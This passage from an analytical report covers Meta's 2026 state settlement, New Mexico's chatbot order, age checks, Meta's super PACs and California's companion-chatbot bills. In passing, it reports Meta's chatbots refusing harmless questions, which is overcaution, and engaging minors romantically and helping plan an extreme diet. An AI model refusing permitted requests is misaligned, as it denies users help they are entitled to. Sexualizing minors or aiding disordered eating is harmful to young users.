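The settlement interrupted a trial of four states' claims in its second week, according to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, so the court never decided whether those allegations were true. Meta may have paid so much because it feared losing, or because it wanted to end years of litigation in dozens of states. The settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing over social media, let alone chatbots.

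Torrez, whose state was not part of the deal, said it fell short of what New Mexico had won. He told Gioino that he had hoped for a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot interactions with minors (*Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). Torrez had an interest in presenting his own victory as stronger, but the terms that Meta and the states publicized support him on this point. Those terms include a default limit of two hours a day, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., and stronger age verification, but nothing on what a chatbot may say.

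The other states did better on enforcement because their agreement provides for an independent auditor, while New Mexico has a chatbot ban but no monitor.

Whether those states could still sue Meta over its chatbots depends on the release, the part of a settlement that lists the claims a party gives up. Colorado's account describes claims about social media features and the sharing of Facebook data, and a case about a chatbot's replies would rest on different facts. But a release can cover more than the original complaint, so Colorado's account does not show whether the states gave up chatbot claims.

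On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern", Whitford and Miller (2026) reported in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*. They expected attorneys general to put more pressure on chatbot developers. Torrez was already drafting state legislation on chatbots.

### Age checks and their costs

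New Mexico's chatbot order and the settlement's limits for teenagers both depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid called age verification "the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents" but concluded that he could do little to improve it for younger users.

Biedscheid decided that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act barred him from making Meta ask children for personal data or track them passively, even to check their age. The 1998 federal law restricts the collection of personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission had said in early 2026 that it would not enforce the law against some age checks, but Biedscheid noted that the agency could change that policy.

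He thought determining a user's age was easier near 18, because many users that age have a driver's license or a long enough record of online activity for Meta to estimate their age. Users around 13 usually have neither. He rejected as unworkable the state's suggestions for that group, which included having a judge determine a child's age.

So he adopted Meta's own proposals, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Within two years, Meta must try to build a model that predicts whether a user is under 13. It must ask suspected under-13s for proof of age and mark their accounts for deletion if they don't provide it within 30 days. If Meta believes someone is under 18 but can't tell their exact age, it must treat that person as a minor until they prove otherwise.

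Age checks affect adults too, because a company has to check every user to find the children. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Gioino that the multistate settlement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance". Some people will have to hand over an identity document or a facial scan to keep using a service normally. Estimating age from activity Meta already records avoids the need for a document, but it means drawing more conclusions from people's private behavior.

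An adult whom Meta mistakes for a teenager loses AI characters and romantic roleplay until the error is corrected. That is an annoyance, but losing a whole account, with its contacts and messages, is much worse. Age checks are therefore easier to defend for companion chatbots than for social media as a whole, although people may reasonably object to showing identification for either.

Ruane also objected that the settlement would limit young people's access to content and services regardless of their individual needs. New Mexico's chatbot order is narrower, since it forbids romance with the chatbot but lets teenagers ask for advice about real relationships. It is unclear whether Meta AI can reliably tell the two apart. Common Sense Media's testers had already seen Meta's chatbots refuse some harmless questions, and the threat of penalties gives Meta a reason to refuse more of them.

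## Meta's political spending and state AI laws

State legislatures can impose rules on chatbots without first proving in court that a company harmed anyone. They were already considering many such rules when Reuters published Meta's chatbot policies. Meta told CIO Dive that states had introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. CalMatters counted more than 50 considered by California's legislature alone since December 2024. Meta responded by funding four super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates.

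### Why state races matter to Meta

AI companies mostly prefer preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want one national framework and argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. President Trump has also pushed for preemption. But on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years.

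That left the states free to continue. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) described busy statehouses as tech companies' biggest problem, because Congress looked unlikely to pass significant tech regulation soon.

Preemption might not have spared Meta from state rules on children. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the federal law it proposed would leave state child-safety protections in place. A company concerned about those protections would therefore still have reason to care who sits in state legislatures, even if Congress passed that law.

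### Meta's four super PACs

Meta announced the first committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, in late August 2025, about two weeks after the Reuters story. It supports California candidates of either party who favor AI and oppose strict regulation. A Meta spokesperson said the state's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation, block AI progress", according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*.

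The American Technology Excellence Project followed on September 23. It works in other states and also supports candidates from both parties. Brian Baker, a Republican operative, runs it with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. According to Bowden (2025) in *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation*, one of the group's stated aims is to ensure that parents are in charge of how their children use AI apps.

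The committee's slogan about putting parents in charge fits a state law requiring companies to give parents better controls, which Meta was already building. It fits much less well with a law forbidding companies to offer children certain chatbots at all, because a ban would take the decision away from parents as well as from Meta.

The other two committees are Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans and began in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats and began in Illinois.

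### Contributions and refunds

Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to the California committee. According to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), a Daily Beast story based on reporting by The New York Times, the first committee refunded $22 million and the second $3 million in July and August 2026. The refunds reduced Meta's total contribution from $65 million to $40 million.

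| Committee | Candidates it supports | Money received | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Both parties, several states | $45 million | Refunded $22 million to Meta |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Both parties, California | $20 million | Refunded $3 million to Meta |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans, first in Texas | $2.75 million by March 31, 2026 | Spent $1.36 million by that date |
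| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats, first in Illinois | $2.75 million by March 31, 2026 | Spent $694,332 by that date |

The figures for the two smaller committees come from their Internal Revenue Service filings, which ProPublica summarizes in *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*. These figures shouldn't be added to the $65 million, because Anastasakos describes that sum as spread across all four committees, and Meta's payments to the two larger ones already total $65 million. The smaller committees' money presumably came out of the $45 million.

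Meta took back nearly half of what it had given the American Technology Excellence Project but only 15% of the California money. A spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to say why Meta had made them.

One possible reason for the refunds is that AI money had become a liability for candidates. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the largest AI super PACs also cut back after the primaries as voters grew angry about data centers and jobs. Meta may also have needed less money once the primaries had settled the races it cared about. The refunds may also have been related to child safety, since the judge in New Mexico's case ruled against Meta in August and the other states settled with it that month, but the first refund came in July, before either event.

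The super PACs were only part of Meta's political spending. CalMatters found that Meta spent nearly $30 million to influence California politics in 2025, including the $20 million for the committee and at least $4.6 million on lobbying state officials. That was far more than it spent on lobbying there in any other year since 2010.

### How the candidates fared

Meta's best-documented support for a candidate went to Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor of California. Meta's committee spent about $1.2 million to support him. In Texas, a committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries, including races for the legislature and for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

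Meta's win rate is harder to calculate because most accounts of the California results combine its candidates with those of Google, Uber, cryptocurrency investors and other tech donors. After the June primary, the opinion column *Tech Bet Big on California* (Smith, 2026) declared Big Tech the loser while officials were still counting ballots. That judgment looked premature by November, when *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) counted ten tech-backed Democrats on their way to the legislature. A version of the story published the next day, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*, counted nine. *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reported that almost all the candidates favored by the new tech-backed super PACs won.

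Those wins are weak evidence that the money worked, because a donor who backs likely winners will have a good record even if the advertisements persuade nobody. In KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*, political analysts said the committees won mostly by backing Democrats in safe Democratic districts. Spending could still matter in those districts, since California's primary system can send two Democrats to the general election, and tech donors often backed a moderate against a progressive.

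Meta's part in these results was also limited. Tech companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's legislative races. Meta's California committee had $17 million of its 2025 funding left after the refund, and some of that went to the governor's race. It could therefore have supplied at most about a third of the legislative spending. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) found that tech interests accounted for at least 20% of contributions to outside groups in those races. Companies use such groups because an individual may give a legislative candidate only $5,900 per election, while the state does not limit independent spending.

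National reports of AI political spending failing in November are mostly about committees other than Meta's. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Meta's four committees support state candidates, so that total and the South Carolina defeat are not evidence of how they did.

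### California's two chatbot bills

When Meta announced its California committee, the legislature was considering two bills about companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025.

SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla, took effect in January 2026. The law requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

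The law would not have prohibited much of what made Meta's leaked rules notorious. The "acceptable" reply to a high school student, for example, included no explicit image and did not tell the student to have sex. New Mexico's court order is stricter on this point because it covers "romantic" interactions.

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have gone much further. It would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating and engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

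"Foreseeably capable" is a demanding test because, like New Mexico's order, it has no exception for rare harmful replies. Common Sense Media, which backed the bill, had already got Meta AI to help plan an extreme diet, so Meta would have struggled to offer teenagers a companion chatbot under such a law. Newsom objected that the broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. His concern was reasonable, since no company could be sure of passing the test. Supporters could answer that a company should wait until its product is safer, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters three months after Newsom's objection.

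The industry opposed AB 1064, the stricter of the two bills. Opponents included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two trade groups to which Meta belongs. Meta helped support these groups through its membership, but that doesn't establish that it asked them to oppose the bill. The company says it does not always agree with the groups it joins.

A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. In Congress, Hawley's GUARD Act would bar AI companions for minors.

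### Meta's campaign for app-store age checks

Meta supports one kind of child-safety law, which would require app stores to check users' ages and so leave most of the work to Apple and Google. It also wants the stores to get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app.

Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas followed in May. Congress has a similar bill, the App Store Accountability Act. Six of Meta's quarterly lobbying reports from January 2025 through September 2026 named it, and two named the Kids Online Safety Act, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. The reports don't include Meta's position on the bill, but the company's policy page does. The House bill has not had a passage vote.

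A reasonable argument for checking age in the app store is that a parent could approve every app in one place, and a child could not give different apps different birth dates. Meta would also know more about its users, which could increase its responsibilities. California's version, AB 1043, takes effect in January 2027. It requires app stores and operating systems to send apps a user's age range, and it treats an app that receives this signal as knowing the user's age. SB 243's rules for minors apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, so Meta would find it harder to say that it had not known. Meta supported AB 1043 anyway, so avoiding responsibility can't be the whole explanation for its campaign.

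But age checks don't control what a chatbot says once a teenager has opened it. A parent who approves Instagram hasn't approved a romantic conversation with Meta AI. People can also reach the chatbot through a web browser, bypassing the app store. These laws can help a company apply its rules for teenagers, but they don't determine what those rules should be.

### Did Meta spend to escape child-safety rules?

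Meta may have funded its California committee before the Reuters story, though the timing looks suspicious because it announced the committee within weeks of the story. *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), a CalMatters analysis republished by Piedmont Exedra, dates the $20 million transfer to July 2025, and Reuters did not send Meta its questions until early August. The New York Times dates the transfer to August. If the July date is right, a more likely trigger is the Senate's rejection of limits on state AI laws that month.

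Chatbots could still have been a motive, because Meta had reason to worry about child-safety bills well before its rulebook became public. Legislators had introduced SB 243 and AB 1064 early in 2025, and in April The Wall Street Journal had reported on sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots.

Meta also had other reasons to spend. It owns AI data center campuses in Texas, where the comptroller administers a tax exemption for data centers but does not write chatbot laws. Anastasakos reports that Meta's committees were especially active in states considering AI legislation or a pause on data center construction. California was also working on SB 53, which requires certain AI companies to publish their safety protocols and has little to do with children's use of chatbots.

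The choice of targets would be better evidence than the dates. The case against Meta would be much stronger if it had tried to defeat Padilla or Bauer-Kahan, but the reported examples of its spending are support for candidates it favored, such as Becerra. The best-known campaign against an AI law's author was run by Leading the Future, a group separate from Meta's committees. It spent more than $8.1 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety.

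Advertisements are less useful as evidence of motive. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI groups took as their model, ran many ads in 2024 that never mentioned cryptocurrency. A Meta committee could support a candidate because of their views on chatbots while running ads about the cost of living.

Meta's public explanation is that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies, confuses parents and protects teenagers inconsistently. Some of this is fair, since a 15-year-old shouldn't get worse protection by moving from New Mexico to Texas. But Meta could apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, and its own app-store campaign has added to the patchwork. Texas and Utah require parental consent for downloads, while California's law relies on an age entered when someone sets up a device. Meta seems to object mainly to state laws that restrict its own products.

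Meta therefore seems to have spent money to elect officials who would regulate AI lightly, and it could expect them to resist stricter chatbot rules for children, among other laws. But there is no good evidence that escaping those rules was its main purpose.

Campaign finance filings record who gave money, when, how much and to whom, but not what Meta wanted in return. Meta says it makes no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return", though it also says its committees support candidates who share its policy priorities. A company can help such candidates win without any bargain. Filings also cannot show that money changed a vote, because a legislator who opposes a chatbot bill after receiving Meta's support may have opposed it all along. Any questionnaires that the committees sent to candidates would reveal more, particularly if they included questions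 about chatbots and children.
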